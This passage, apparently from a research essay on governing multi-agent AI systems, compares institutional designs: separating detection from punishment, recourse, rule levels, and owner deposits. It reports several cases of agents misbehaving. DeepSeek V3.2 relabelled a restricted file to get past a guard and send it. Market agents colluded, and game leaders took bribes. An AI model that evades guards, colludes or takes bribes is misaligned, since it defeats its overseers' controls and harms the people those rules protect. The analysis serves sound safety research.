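*Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst et al., 2019), which Basir cites, raises the more basic objection that a formula for fairness always leaves something out, because what counts as fair depends on context and procedure, and people can reasonably dispute it. Basir replies that explicit limits let people see and negotiate the trade-offs. That is a good reason to publish the limits, but it doesn't help someone whose complaint concerns something nobody measured. Most of the public constitution has no obvious test either. A checkable condition is better used as a minimum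 standard, with a person available to hear complaints about the rest.

### Keeping detection apart from punishment

Institutional AI assigns detection to the Oracle and punishment to the Controller. In Ruan and Zhang's design, software collects the evidence, and a panel of at least five people with no ties to any agent in the economy judges it. Ostrom's fourth principle is less strict, since it lets users monitor each other as long as the monitors are accountable.

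Concentrated power caused trouble in two experiments. In Hyland-Wood and colleagues' simulated town, the host was dishonest, and in Baltaji and Varshney's games, leaders took bribes. Neither experiment tested separation of powers.

Detection and punishment don't always need to be separate. On Wikipedia, the same administrator can notice a rogue bot and block it, which is acceptable because the block is public and other people can review it. Separation also doesn't solve the problem of missing evidence, as the innocent people blamed in Copperhollow show. It mainly protects against a dishonest or biased enforcer, so it matters most where a penalty is secret or hard to reverse. None of the experiments tested its effect directly by running the same detector with and without the power to punish.

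### Giving agents and people recourse

An agent that is blocked from an action needs a permitted way to finish its work. In *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem*, a company's agent handles a confidential file that it may not send to another company without approval, even though a specialist there would do a better job. One software guard traced the file's restrictions to their origin. It blocked forbidden attempts in 51 of 384 episodes, and in 44 of these the agent then completed the task properly.

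A second guard, which trusted the file's current label, blocked attempts in 32 episodes, but in eight of them the agent later broke the rule anyway. Letting an agent try again is therefore useful when the guard is sound, but when the guard is weak it also gives the agent another chance to get past it.

People harmed by an agent need a way to challenge a decision and have it put right. Ostrom's sixth principle, Basir's redress officer and Ruan and Zhang's panel are meant to provide this. The false alarms on ClawHub show why it is needed. But a right to reverse a decision is of little use to people who don't know about it, like the Wikipedia editor whose work ClueBot NG removed. Scott Shambaugh, the target of an OpenClaw agent's blog post, had no institution to turn to.

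None of the controlled experiments measured how many mistakes an appeal corrects. The Copperhollow simulation would be well suited to measuring this because it records who was really guilty. Accused inhabitants could submit evidence, and researchers could count the false accusations that remained. They should also measure how much work it takes to review the appeals. OpenClaw's developers had to dismiss more than half of the security reports they received as invalid, and agents could produce weak appeals far faster than people can read them.

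### Changing the rules without losing them

Ostrom distinguished three levels of rules. Operational rules determine, for example, how much coffee each café may take. Collective-choice rules determine how members set that amount, and constitutional rules determine who may take part in setting it and how. The higher levels are harder to change, so members know what to expect while they adjust the details. Ruan and Zhang follow this pattern by letting agents write rules for particular tasks but allowing only people to change the voting procedure or the constitution. Agents also can't choose how quickly their own bad reputations fade.

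The public goods game supports leaving some rules open to revision, since the constitution found by search came last once the payoffs had changed and nobody could amend it. The fishery shows why some rules need protection from a vote, since the wording of the ballot swayed the result. Separating rules into levels would limit the damage from such a vote, but nobody seems to have tested this with language-model agents.

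A rule can also stop being enforced without anyone deciding to change it. The guard that trusted the file's label failed in this way, because ordinary operations such as relabelling could make a restricted file appear unrestricted. All 22 of this guard's violations involved such operations, and 18 came from one model, DeepSeek V3.2. In one run, the model identified that the rules blocked the better option, relabelled the file and sent it, without being told to look for a loophole. The other guard accepted a change in permission only after a recognised event, such as an approval.

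*Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (2026) argues that rules get lost whenever agents summarise, delegate or update their memory. Suppose the café owner's agent must ask before spending more than €500, and it hands the purchase of a grinder to a second agent. If the handover mentions only the grinder, the second agent may spend €600 without asking. The paper proposes storing each constraint as a signed record that passes to every agent doing part of the work, and having software check it before critical actions. In the paper's test, filtering only the final answers left problems in the agents' internal messages, while checks at each step exposed them.

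*Securing Agentic AI* (2026) similarly argues that security depends on an agent's behaviour over time, and calls for guarantees about sequences of actions, such as the café's two €300 charges. But making constraints harder to lose also makes them harder to update. If the owner raises her limit after coffee prices double, every agent that inherited the old limit has to receive the change. Signed constraints therefore need version numbers and a way to withdraw them.

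### Naming who answers

In Ruan and Zhang's design, every agent, tool and sub-agent inherits a human owner from whoever created it. Owners deposit money that they can lose if their agents misbehave. The deposit deters cheating only if the expected loss, which is the chance of detection times the deposit times the share forfeited, exceeds the gain. With a 50% chance of detection, a €1,000 deposit and a penalty of half the deposit, the expected loss is €250. An owner who could make €400 by cheating would still expect to profit.

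Wikipedia is the best evidence for this principle, since Addbot's operator had a reputation to lose. But Wikipedia's later trouble with language-model agents shows that requiring a named owner works only if someone verifies the name and it is hard to hide. The named person also needs real control, which the employee with 72 seconds to check each refund did not have.

Ruan and Zhang go further and argue that if each agent is aligned with its owner and owners are accountable, the whole group will come to act as people collectively want. They assume that most owners are reasonable. But the agents in the Cournot market served their firms well by dividing the market, and the firms' owners would have had no reason to stop them. Holding owners responsible protects buyers only if a rule forbids collusion and someone detects the breach. The planned experiment won't show how real owners respond, because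 programs with fixed decision rules stand in for the human judges.

### Whether incentives are enough

Pierucci and colleagues argue that AI systems may lack reliable equivalents of the moral commitments and concern for reputation that support human institutions, so Institutional AI relies on formal sanctions instead. In *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*, Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026) conclude nearly the opposite, that no set of incentives will be enough unless the agents also care about others' welfare.

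In one example, two firms' agents develop software together. A contract can ensure that each agent contributes something, but it can't distinguish high effort from low. Suppose each earns 3 if both make a high effort and 1 if both make a low one. If only one works hard, it earns 0 and the other earns 4. Each agent then does better with low effort whatever the other does, so both choose low effort and earn 1.

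When a prosocial agent chooses how hard to work, it adds λ times the group's total earnings to its own. If its partner works hard, high effort is worth 3 + 6λ to the agent and low effort is worth 4 + 4λ, so it prefers high effort once λ exceeds ½. The threshold is the same if its partner does not work hard.

The general proof concerns situations that a contract has to treat alike even though the best action differs between them. It assumes that under every available contract, self-interested agents would sometimes have reason to abandon the best outcome. Some loss of welfare follows almost immediately from this assumption, so the argument depends on how often the assumption holds for real contracts. Huang, Tharas and colleagues accept that the result fails if a contract can cover everything relevant or offer unlimited payments for the right outcome. The first version of *Mechanism Design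 Is Not Enough* referred to a loss that "no realistic mechanism" could eliminate, while the conference abstract has "no common mechanism".

In simulations where language-model agents shared a limited resource, prosocial agents earned more as a group and survived more often than selfish ones under every type of contract and with every model tested. Contracts also helped, so these results are a reason to combine them with prosocial agents.

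But prosocial agents are easy to exploit. In the example, one that works hard beside a selfish partner earns 0 while the partner earns 4. Huang, Tharas and colleagues therefore want a way to certify that an agent is cooperative, which would require a trustworthy institution. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* points out that prosocial prompts and training help only when model providers and users choose them. In the foundation's experiments, recent models consistently chose the selfish option in one-off dilemmas. A firm choosing between a generous agent and a selfish one may well pick whichever earns it more.

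Agents that try to help everyone can still interfere with each other. *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* describes a task in which four agents request shares of 100 units of computing capacity. When GPT-4.1 Mini agents had to maximise only their own principal's payoff, the group achieved 99.7% efficiency. When they had to maximise the total payoff, efficiency fell to 82.5% because some agents requested enough capacity for other agents' tasks as well as their own. This finding is tentative because the researcher had not planned the analysis in advance. Capping each request at 30 units raised the efficiency of the agents maximising the total to 95.8% when they didn't know the cap and 90.3% when they did.
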